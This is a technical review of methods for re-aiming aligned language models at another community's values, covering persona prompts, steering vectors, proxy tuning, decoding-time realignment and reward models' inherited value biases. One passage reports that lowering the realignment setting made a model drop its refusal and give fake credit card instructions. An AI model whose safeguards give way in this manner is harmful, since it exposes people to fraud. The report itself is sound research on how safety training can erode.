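Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, and the profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile made the models rate comments as more offensive. Combining attributes made the results worse, and the profile of a Black woman caused the largest loss in the study, equal to moving the model's ratings about a third of a step further from the group's.

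Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause. They tested 11 models in both untuned and tuned versions, and a profile helped every group in the untuned versions. But the untuned models matched all annotators less well without a profile, so they had more room to improve. The effects are also small on average, about an eighth of a rating step for Black annotators. When adapting a model to another community, the direction of the error is more worrying than its size, because developers are most likely to write profiles for the groups that a model represents badly.

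### How to build a steering vector

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them through the words the model reads. These activations, also called the hidden state, are a long list of numbers that the model computes for every token after each of its layers. The developer collects pairs of texts that differ in the value of interest, such as the Kenyan pupil's question followed by a religious reply and the same question followed by a secular one. The developer then runs both texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second text's activations from the first's.

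Write $a^{+}_{i,\ell}$ and $a^{-}_{i,\ell}$ for the activations that the two texts of pair $i$ produce at layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average difference over $n$ pairs, and the developer adds a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the hidden state $h_\ell$ while the model writes:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{+}_{i,\ell} - a^{-}_{i,\ell}\big), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

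Averaging removes accidental differences. If one pair gives a difference of (2, 1) and another gives (2, −1), the average is (2, 0). But any difference that all the pairs share stays in the vector. If the religious replies are always longer than the secular ones, the vector will also make answers longer.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations but does not remove the influence of the source community's reward. In the pupil's example, the source model favours the secular reply by 2 in log-probability and the ideal target model favours the religious reply by 1, so the vector must shift the gap by 3. The same vector at the same strength may shift the gap on another question by far more or far less.

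### Steering along the two survey dimensions

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, built vectors for the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. They turned ten topics from the World Values Survey into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. For instance, the survey's question on the importance of religion became a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half of the dilemmas to build the vectors and the other half to test them.

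The researchers chose dilemmas because models often avoid answering survey questions. Llama refused 10% of the survey questions when the prompt told it to be a person living in the target country, and 30% when the prompt gave a detailed profile built from that country's survey answers. For the dilemmas, the researchers measured the probabilities the model assigned to options A and B, so it could not decline to answer. They also tested the dilemmas on 65 Vietnamese respondents, whose direct survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten topics.

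The tests covered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families) and four target countries (Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam). The vectors contain no information about any country. The researchers selected the four layers in each model where steering had the strongest and most consistent effect, then chose the strength $\alpha$ that brought the model closest to each country's position in the survey. Raising $\alpha$ above about 0.5 to 0.6 moved the models no further, so a vector may be unable to bring a model to some countries' positions.

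Combining the vector with the detailed profile brought all three models closer to the human positions, on average, than either method alone. The improvement was statistically significant for every model-country pair except Gemma with Denmark. Llama did not improve significantly with the prompt alone.

Steering a model along one dimension also moved it 72% to 81% as far along the other. Adding the profile lowered this to 53% for Llama but only to 73% and 74% for the other two models. In workplace dilemmas, Llama's figure stayed above 80% with or without the profile. The two dimensions are also correlated across countries in the survey, so some of this movement may be realistic. But a developer who wants to make a model more religious without making it less tolerant has limited control.

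The models also lost some general knowledge. On a multilingual test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.4% with the vector alone and to 53–54% with both methods. With both methods, Qwen lost about 3 points and Llama lost 1 to 2. The detailed profile alone lowered Gemma's accuracy to 56.2%, about as much as the vector did, so some of the drop comes from giving the model a national identity, whichever method is used.

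### Learning a vector from preferences

An average difference shows how two kinds of text differ inside the model. Adding it will not necessarily make the model write better replies of the desired kind. Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), an earlier method, instead learns the vector from preference pairs, using the DPO loss with the model's weights frozen. Let $\rho_{v}(y)$ be the factor by which adding the vector $v$ changes the probability of reply $y$. Training minimises

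$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(d\,\beta\log\rho_{dv}(y_w) - d\,\beta\log\rho_{dv}(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $d$ is randomly 1 or −1. When $d$ is 1, adding the vector should favour the chosen reply $y_w$. When $d$ is −1, subtracting it should favour the rejected reply $y_l$.

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) keeps this loss but learns the vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder. Each number in a hidden state usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero at any one time, so that each feature represents something closer to a single concept. YaPO encodes the hidden state, adds the learned vector to the features, sets any negative features to zero and decodes the result. It also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to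 reproduce, so a vector of zeros leaves the model unchanged.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B on everyday norms in fifteen cultural settings across five languages. The questions distinguished between countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco. Each question had two versions, one that named the country and one that required the model to infer it from dialect and context. The table gives averages for the version that named the country. An external judge model scored open-ended answers out of 10.

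| Method | Portuguese, multiple choice | Arabic, multiple choice | Portuguese, open-ended | Arabic, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2% | 21.7% | 5.79 | 3.07 |
| Average difference | 42.8% | 21.7% | 2.64 | 2.07 |
| Average difference, sparse features | 39.0% | 21.1% | 5.82 | 2.92 |
| BiPO | 31.2% | 23.9% | 6.15 | 3.21 |
| YaPO | 44.0% | 24.7% | 5.92 | 3.21 |

YaPO did best at multiple choice, but its lead over the plain average-difference method was small in Portuguese, and no method helped much in Arabic. BiPO did best on open-ended questions in Portuguese. YaPO's clearest advantage on open-ended questions was in Arabic, when the question did not name the country. It scored 3.37 there, compared with 3.12 for BiPO and 2.97 for the unsteered model.

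Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. The average-difference method raised Portuguese multiple-choice accuracy by more than 16 points but cut the score for written answers by more than half. Dang and colleagues tested their average-difference vectors on choices between A and B, so their results don't show how the steered models would write.

YaPO barely affected general knowledge, lowering the score on a standard test from 57.6% to about 57.2%. It also trained faster than BiPO. However, Google's Gemini models generated the reference answers, and the researchers then filtered and curated them. A higher score against these answers means closer agreement with the edited Gemini account of Moroccan customs. No Moroccans rated the steered model's replies.

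### Steering towards an official list of values

The largest of these datasets, from *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), contains dilemmas about twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, equality, the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. The list matches the "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, and the dilemmas' topics came from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The target is therefore closer to an official standard than to a sample of what Chinese people prefer.

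A DeepSeek model wrote the dilemmas and two options for each. Two trained annotators reviewed all 19,200 Chinese items and kept the 14,400 that both approved. With translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, the total came to 86,400.

The researchers computed an average-difference vector for each value and scaled it to length 1. They added it only at the layers where the two kinds of option produced the most different activations, and only when the hidden state already pointed far enough in the vector's direction. The second condition is meant to keep the vector from affecting unrelated conversations.

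In tests on four models and four languages, the models' agreement with the value-aligned behaviour rose by 5.87 points on average, but the gains were very uneven. Mistral-7B had the lowest starting score in Chinese and rose from 63.6 to 83.4. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, gained between 0.3 and 2.4 points. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two options, its support for the value-aligned one rose from 62.6% to 68.2% in Chinese and from 61.7% to 71.0% in Japanese. The Chinese results also varied by value, from a gain of 15.6 points for the rule of law to a loss of 0.2 for freedom.

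Vectors built from the Chinese dilemmas also raised scores in all five other languages. This is useful for a developer with data in only one of a community's languages, and it suggests that the models represent these choices in partly the same way across languages. But the test dilemmas were translations of Chinese ones, so the result doesn't show that the vectors suit dilemmas typical of Russia or Mexico.

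The dilemmas limit what the study can show about culture, because the option that conflicts with the value puts short-term or personal gain first. A vector that separates honest, public-spirited behaviour from selfishness could score well without capturing anything specifically Chinese, and American raters would probably prefer many of the same options.

The method had small side effects on Qwen3-8B, lowering scores by 0.49 points on humanities questions and 0.28 on science and technology, with no loss elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suggest that humanities questions suffer most because they are closer to social values. Results from the other methods they tested are mixed. One lowered humanities scores by 6.8 points, more than in any other subject, while two others lowered science and technology scores by about 5 points and humanities scores by only 1.5. The choice of layers mattered more. Steering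 every layer lowered the agreement score by 5 points and made the text much more repetitive.

### Why steering one value moves others

Two steering vectors often point in partly the same direction, so adding one also adds some of the other. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) measures this overlap and develops a correction.

Suppose one vector makes replies more religious and another makes them more deferential to authority. Each has length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.7. The developer wants more religion and no change in deference, which is a request of $w = (1, 0)$. Adding the religion vector moves the hidden state by 1 along the religion direction and also by 0.7 along the deference direction. The Gram matrix, which lists the cosines between all the vectors, gives both numbers:

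$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Increasing the strength does not help, since the leak grows in proportion. The developer has to find coefficients $c$ for the two vectors that produce the requested movement, so that $Gc = w$. The solution is

$$c = G^{-1}w = \frac{1}{1-0.7^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.7 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.96 \\ -1.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

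The developer adds 1.96 times the religion vector and subtracts 1.37 times the deference vector. Because the cosine between the two vectors is 0.7, this moves the hidden state by $1.96 - 0.7 \times 1.37 = 1$ along the religion direction and by $0.7 \times 1.96 - 1.37 = 0$ along the deference direction. The combined vector is 1.4 times as long as the original religion vector, so it disturbs the hidden state more. At a cosine of 0.87, it would be twice as long as the original.

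Pan and colleagues tested the correction on 200 questions about climate change and four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. They built a vector for each value by subtracting the model's activations under a neutral prompt from its activations under a persona that stresses that value, such as an environmental justice advocate. The cosine similarity between pairs of vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Most of the overlap came from a component common to all four, which the researchers interpret as a general shift from neutral to opinionated writing.

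A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. A score of 50% means no change. The net steering effect is the score for the intended value minus the average score for the other three. On Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9 points to 14.0. The score for the intended value rose only slightly, from 55.2% to 56.8%, while the average for the others fell from 49.4% to 42.9%.

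The uncorrected vectors had left the emphasis on the other values almost unchanged, at 49.4%, and the correction pushed it below its starting point, so that fall is not quite the removal of a leak. An answer of limited length that says more about justice has less room for economics, and an overlap between the vectors may have been hiding this loss. The net effect counts suppression of other values as success, but 49.4% is the better result for a developer who wants those values left alone.

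Human annotators judged 240 of the comparisons, and their judgments suggest a different source for the gain. They said the steered answer stressed the intended value more in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, they chose the steered answer in 14% of cases with the correction and 12% without it. These figures count only the cases where people chose the steered answer, so they don't show whether the correction made answers stress the other values less. The annotators agreed with the judge model about 70% of the time.

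The main experiment covered one topic and a small model. The correction also helped by 11.7 points on medical ethics questions, but on Llama-3.1-8B it raised the net effect only from about 1 point to between 3 and 4. It can also reduce the net effect. When the request was to emphasize social justice and future generations equally, the uncorrected vectors had a net effect of 15.5 points and the corrected ones 3.5. The vectors for these two values overlap heavily (their cosine is 0.87), which helps here because each also pushes towards the other requested value.

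Other ways of finding directions had the same problem. Pan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect which values a question involves, and the resulting directions hardly overlapped. Steering with them had a net effect of 5.8 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, about the same as the uncorrected persona vectors, and almost no effect on the larger model. A direction that helps recognise a value may not be useful for changing how the model writes about it.

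### Is steering better than a prompt?

Pan and colleagues also tried requesting each value in a system prompt, such as "Please emphasize social equity and fairness in your response". These prompts had a net effect of 16.9 points, compared with 14.0 for corrected steering, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended heavily on wording. On 50 of the questions, three versions of the same request had net effects of 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2 points, with the persona version highest, compared with 15.3 for steering.

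*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) found a much larger advantage for prompting. Gemma 3 12B answered 150 multiple-choice questions in English about everyday situations rooted in German, Spanish or Bulgarian culture. The model picked the option typical of the target culture 32.7% of the time by default, 86.0% when prompted to take the perspective of someone from that culture, and 33.3% with steering. Training a small adapter with DPO left the figure at 32.7%.

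The comparison puts steering at a disadvantage because Manev built the vectors from facts on which the model's English answers differed from its answers in the target language, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. On facts of that kind, steering worked about as well as the prompt. The low score shows that a vector for such facts doesn't carry over to customs and preferences, but a vector built from value dilemmas might still work. The prompt may also have indicated to the model which option would be scored as correct. However, steering did the most damage to the model's answers about ordinary facts. At one setting, the Bulgarian vector made answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, while prompting changed very little.

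Half of Bounhar and colleagues' questions name the country and half don't, so their data also show how naming the country compares with steering. For written answers in Portuguese, naming the country without steering scored 5.79, higher than any steering method without the name. In Arabic, YaPO without the name scored 3.37, against 3.07 for the name alone. On multiple-choice questions in Portuguese, YaPO without the name reached 38.2%, against 26.2% for the name alone. Naming the country seems to help most where the model already writes well about it.

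A developer with access to the running model can combine prompting and steering. On 100 of the climate questions, Pan and colleagues measured a net effect of 17.1 points for the prompt alone, 12.9 for corrected steering alone, and 27.7 for the prompt with half-strength steering. Answers from this combination were about as fluent as those from steering alone. Combining the prompt with full-strength steering raised the net effect to 37.3 points but made the text less natural by the usual statistical measure. Dang and colleagues also found that combining methods worked best, with a profile and a vector together coming closest to the survey positions.

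Steering also gives the developer a numerical setting, $\alpha$, that doesn't depend on phrasing the way a request for "some" attention to faith does. The developer can raise $\alpha$ in small steps and stop when raters from the community are satisfied. However, the setting may not work evenly across questions. In Pan and colleagues' tests, corrected steering had a net effect of 21.5 points on questions that already involved the intended value and 8.2 on the rest. A vector for religious values might therefore change the answer to the pupil's question about God much more than the reply to a message that describes a loss without mentioning faith.

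## Can the model's word choices be reweighted as it writes?

Activation steering requires control of the running model. Decoding-time reweighting changes the probabilities of the next token as a model writes, and it needs only the model's scores for the candidate tokens. These scores are called logits, and the model computes one for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the results by their sum. If there are only two candidates, scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 73% and 27%. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and scores the whole vocabulary again.

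### Borrowing the difference between two small models

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, correct a large model's scores with a pair of small ones. In proxy tuning, the developer tunes a small model and keeps an untuned copy, its twin. At every step, the developer adds the difference between their scores to the large model's scores:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{large}} + (s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}})$$

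Suppose a user wants help writing to relatives about a job offer abroad, and raters from the target community prefer letters written on behalf of the whole household. The model's next word is either "I" or "we".

| | Score for "I" | Score for "we" | Probability of "we" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Small model tuned for the community | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Its untuned twin | 1 | 1 | 50% |
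| Large model after the correction | 1 | 2 | 73% |

Tuning lowered the small model's score for "I" by 1 and raised its score for "we" by 1, so the large model's scores change by the same amounts. Subtracting the untuned twin's scores cancels the errors the two small models share. *Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. When the researchers compared the small tuned model with the large model instead of with its small twin, the robots' success rate fell from 64% to 55%.

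The original tests used Meta's Llama 2 models. The small pair for general instruction following was the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned base version. Averaged over five measures, proxy tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned 13-billion-parameter model and Meta's chat version of the same model, and 88% of the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last row of the table uses a small model trained for programming.

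| Test | Small tuned model alone | 70B, untuned | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% |

Proxy tuning nearly matched direct tuning on open-ended instructions but fell far short on mathematics and programming. On a second programming test, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored lower than the small model alone (50.6% against 53.6%). Liu, Han and colleagues found that the method mostly promoted words that carry reasoning or style. If this pattern holds for communities, proxy tuning will be better at adopting a community's way of speaking than at using knowledge that the small model lacks.

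### Which twin to subtract

The large model in the Llama 2 tests was untuned, but a developer adapting an aligned model to another community starts with one that already follows the source community. In the Kenyan pupil's case, this model has rewards of (2, 0) for the secular and religious replies. The difference between a small model tuned on the target community's judgments and its untuned version adds (0, 1). The sum is (2, 1), so the corrected model still gives the secular reply 73% of the time, just as it would after further training with a KL penalty.

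Under the formula, subtracting a small model tuned on the *source* community's judgments, instead of an untuned one, gives rewards of (2, 0) + (0, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), and the secular reply falls to 27%, as in the ideal target model. Such a small model may already exist, because developers often release one model family in several sizes. But the two sizes may not have learned the source raters' preferences equally well, so the subtraction can remove too little or too much. Like any full subtraction of the source reward, it also removes shared preferences that the small target model has not learned. Liu, Han and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

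### Why a reward for whole answers is hard to use mid-sentence

A developer may have a reward model for the target community but no language model tuned for it. Reward models score finished answers, but the developer needs a score for each possible next token. Chakraborty and colleagues formalise the problem by setting the reward to zero for every token except the one that ends the answer. The value of an earlier token is then the average reward over the possible completions of the answer, and this average depends on which model generates them.

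Suppose an answer to the pupil begins with "Many". It could continue "Many good people have no religion", which has a target reward of 0, or "Many of us learn right from wrong through faith", which has a target reward of 1. If the source model continues with the religious version 10% of the time, the expected reward after "Many" is 0.1. With the rewards used above, the ideal target model would continue that way 69% of the time, so the correct value is 0.69. A developer who estimates a word's value by letting the source model finish the sentence will undervalue openings that suit the target community.

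An earlier method, controlled decoding, estimates these values from the untuned model's continuations, while Transfer Q uses an aligned model's. At each step, Transfer Q takes ten candidate tokens, has the aligned model finish the answer after each one, scores the ten answers with the reward model, and raises the probability of the candidates that led to high scores. The direct version requires a model already aligned with the target reward. GPT-4 compared Transfer Q's answers with the aligned models' own answers on 300 prompts in each of three set-ups. Transfer Q won or tied 70% to 77% of the time, though counting ties overstates its advantage.

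The indirect version is the relevant one for re-aiming because it starts from a model aligned with a different reward. It weights each continuation by how many times as probable it would be under the ideal target model as under the starting model. These weights come from the identity for subtracting one reward and adding another. In the example, the religious continuation gets a weight of 6.9 and the secular one 0.34, and the weighted average over many continuations is the correct 0.69. But the published algorithm draws only one continuation per candidate, so its estimate for "Many" would be 0 nine times out of ten and 6.9 the tenth time.

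Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the indirect version on two pairs of real reward models, where it earned a higher average reward than the other decoding methods. Their proof of how close the method comes to the best possible reward covers only the direct version. Both versions require a lot of computation, since a 100-token answer would take about 1,000 continuations, or some 50,000 tokens that the user never sees.

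### Mixing tuned models and changing their strength

A tuned language model avoids this problem, because tuning has already turned a reward for whole answers into probabilities for the next token. In multi-objective decoding, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine several tuned models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of a weight:

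$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_1^{\,w_1}\,\pi_2^{\,w_2}\cdots\,\pi_M^{\,w_M}, \qquad w_1+\dots+w_M = 1$$

A model's word choices can be reweighted as it writes by taking a weighted average of several models' scores for the next word. The theory assumes that all the models started from one reference model and were trained with the same kind of penalty for diverging from it. In practice they also need the same vocabulary. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally, this method earned 12.8% more reward overall than merging the models' parameters. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness with humour even better, but each new balance would need another training run.

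For two communities, an equal mixture is a compromise, as it is in model merging, and a developer who already has a full-size target model could use that model alone. Shi and colleagues also tried negative weights and obtained meaningful text, which they did not get from merging the models' parameters in the same proportions. However, a weight of 2 on the target model and −1 on the source model would cut the probability of the secular reply to 2%, far below the 27% that the target raters' choices imply.

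Decoding-time realignment needs only one aligned model and its reference model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the two with a single setting $\lambda$:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{ref}}$$

A value of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the aligned model, and values above 1 exaggerate the alignment. The formula would be exact if the developer applied it to whole answers, but that would require comparing every possible answer. Applying it one token at a time is an approximation, though Liu, Guo and colleagues report that the results closely resemble those of a model retrained at the corresponding strength.

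The method is poorly suited to adapting a model to another community's preferences because it changes the strength of everything the source raters taught. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of the source model's secular reply falls from 88% to 73%. At 0 it falls to the reference model's 50%, and only a negative $\lambda$ would take it lower. In one of the researchers' examples, lowering $\lambda$ also weakened the model's refusal to explain how to make a fake credit card. The model refused at $\lambda = 1$, offered "a general overview" at one sixth and gave instructions at 0. At 10 it still refused, but its sentences had begun to lose coherence.

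Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to reduce both. The first is to train a single model to imitate the mixture. They mixed a small reasoning model with a version that other researchers had trained, using 3,800 GPU-hours, to reason better and more briefly. After 200 training steps at $\lambda = 1.5$, the imitating model used 37% fewer tokens than the original, while the other researchers' version used 34% fewer. The imitating model also did at least as well as that version on three mathematics tests.

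Their other method keeps the setting $\lambda$ adjustable. It adds one trainable layer at the bottom of the model, runs the text with and without this layer, and mixes the two sets of scores at the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate was 25.2% for ordinary DPO, 31.0% for the added layer at $\lambda = 2$, and 36.5% for decoding-time realignment with two full models.

The added layer also lowered the Qwen model's score for its second reply on a conversation test, from 7.0 out of 10 before preference tuning to 5.6 at $\lambda = 2$. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contain only single exchanges. But ordinary DPO on the same data raised the score to 7.8, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score did not fall below its starting point of 6.4 at any setting.

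### Guiding a large model with one small reward model

UniARM, from Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, replaces the pool of tuned models with one small model that accepts a list of weights, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. The small model is an autoregressive reward model, which means that its log-probabilities for successive tokens serve as the reward. The developer multiplies the large model's probabilities by the small model's:

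$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}\;\pi_{\text{small}}^{\,1/\beta}$$

The tests mainly measured hypervolume, which is higher when a method reaches better combinations of scores across many weightings. On a 7-billion-parameter model, UniARM scored 129, compared with 109 for the previous best method of this kind (PARM), 89 for multi-objective decoding and 69 for weight merging. The same small guiding model could also guide a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, and there UniARM scored 132 and PARM scored 121.

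A developer could in principle replace helpfulness and harmlessness with the preferences of different communities and set the weights for each user, but Xie and colleagues did not try this. Reward models rather than people scored the answers. The formula also omits the untuned version of the small model, which proxy tuning subtracts, so the preferences that the small model had before tuning count as part of the reward.

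### Extra models, vocabularies and access

Reweighting takes more computation when the extra models are large relative to the main one. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, two extra 7-billion-parameter models add 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model but more than double that of a 13-billion-parameter one. All the models have to stay in memory while the answer is written. In Xie and colleagues' three-objective test, writing 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with a separate reward model for each objective and 8.7 seconds with UniARM. Zhu and colleagues' added layer avoids a second model but still doubles the memory needed to store earlier parts of the conversation.

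The models must also divide text into the same tokens, or their scores refer to different things. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its method groups a model's candidate tokens by the next byte of text each would produce and adds up the probabilities in each group. This makes any two models' scores comparable, and the researchers use it to proxy-tune models with different vocabularies. But the system is slower because it has to write one byte at a time, taking five steps to write *Mungu*, the Swahili word for God.

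Closed models also limit access to the scores. Liu, Han and colleagues updated GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events when its provider revealed only the five most probable tokens at each step. Five may be too few to adapt a model to a community's preferences, because the developer has no score to correct if the community's preferred word is not among them.

### Tests with actual communities

Few studies reweight a model with a real community's preferences. The closest is *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. Each copy writes a comment on the user's question, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all, base its answer on the one that best fits a requested outlook, or compute a separate set of probabilities after reading each comment and average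 them. If the larger model gave the secular answer a probability of 90% after one comment and 20% after another, the average with equal weights would be 55%.

Only this third mode combines probabilities, all of which come from the large model. The community models influence them through text, as a prompt would. The researchers compared the averaged probabilities with survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. For the untuned Llama 2 13B, the average distance fell from 0.329 to 0.274, but the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296. The improvement across models was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%).

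The researchers attribute the gap to the Western content of their news and Reddit data. When they added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by 6.7%. A similar model for Asian cultures reduced it by 5.2% for Japan and India. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add a neglected community later, but a single model represented each continent. The test also measured agreement with surveys, not whether Kenyans or Nigerians preferred the answers.

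An independent test of the method on health questions was less favourable. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the relevant values each answer mentioned. All eight aligned models tested covered more values when simply instructed to reflect diverse perspectives than when used with the method. ChatGPT covered 32% with the instruction and 18% with the community models. Human judges also tended to prefer the prompted answers. The method did relatively better at matching survey distributions.

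*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) compared several methods on real choices from PRISM, though these were the choices of individuals rather than communities. One method, Drift, mixes the scores of several models according to a user's tastes. It correctly predicted which of two replies a person preferred in 56% to 61% of cases, one to two points better than putting the person's past choices in the prompt. The paper's own method, which adds a few words such as "concise" or "empathetic" to the prompt, reached 66% to 67%. Each run had only about 40 test pairs, so Drift's advantage over prompting with past choices amounts to less than one pair per run.

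Later work has mostly cited Modular Pluralism or used it as a baseline, without repeating the experiment on a community's own preferences. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives. The Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues has the data for a direct test. A researcher could tune a small model on the Indian raters' choices, use it to reweight a large model, and ask other Indian raters to compare the results with those from prompting.

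### What a small community model lacks and what it adds

A small model can correct a large one only on subjects that its own tuning covered. If the community's raters never judged replies about grief, the small model's scores on that subject may barely differ from those of its untuned twin. The correction is then close to zero, and the large model answers a bereaved user as the source community would like. The health results may have a similar cause, since Shetty and colleagues reused community models from the original study and found that the models' comments missed many of the relevant views. A model trained on political news probably produces few useful comments about whether to donate a kidney.

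The small model also passes on habits unrelated to the community's values. When Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a small model on mathematics solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, more than 99% of the large model's answers used the same format. Preference data from a community could transfer a tendency toward long answers or bulleted lists in the same way. Subtracting the twin does not prevent this, because the small model acquired the habit during tuning.

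If a method does not subtract the predictions of a copy of the small model from before its community training, the small model's earlier training also affects the output. The community models in *Modular Pluralism* started from a version of Mistral that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. A comment from the "African" model therefore combines descriptions of African cultures with the preferences of whoever shaped Mistral's answers. When the large model summarised the comments, its answers reflected only 51% of them on average, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied.

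## Which of the source community's values remain?

A developer who adapts a model to another community usually wants to keep some of what the source raters taught it, such as clear writing and a reluctance to help with violence. Carry-over is anything else that remains without anyone having chosen to keep it. The KL penalty is one cause, because it leaves the source reward at full weight when training continues from the source model. A model also picks up values from its pretraining text and from the judge models that label its training data. Some habits survive even when a developer tries to remove them.

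### Values inherited from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on people's choices, so the reward model begins with whatever the language model absorbed in pretraining, its initial training on text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this survives the further training.

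Researchers studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

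The pattern held across 54 wordings of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The preferences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so a general tendency to score certain words highly cannot explain them. On average, the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement for Llama-based models.

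The difference was there before anyone trained a reward model. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed it in the probabilities they gave to the same words. Christian and colleagues also treated Llama as if it were a tuned version of Gemma and calculated the implicit reward that would turn one into the other. A plain log-ratio gives too much importance to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for Gemma's probability of a token and $q$ for Llama's, the score is

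$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a large log-ratio, 6.9, but a weighted score of almost zero. A token with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 40% in Llama scores 0.35. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size. A developer choosing between two open models could use the same calculation to compare their values without rater data.

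The researchers trained small Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical comparisons to find out whether preference data removes the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured relationship words even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the others. A public pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its values too.

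Few target communities have close to 100,000 comparisons. Even the Community Alignment dataset has fewer than 50,000 per country on average. But that figure may exaggerate the problem, because general preference data seldom includes a choice between freedom and love. A smaller set of comparisons between replies that differ on the values in question might have more effect. Christian and colleagues did not test this.

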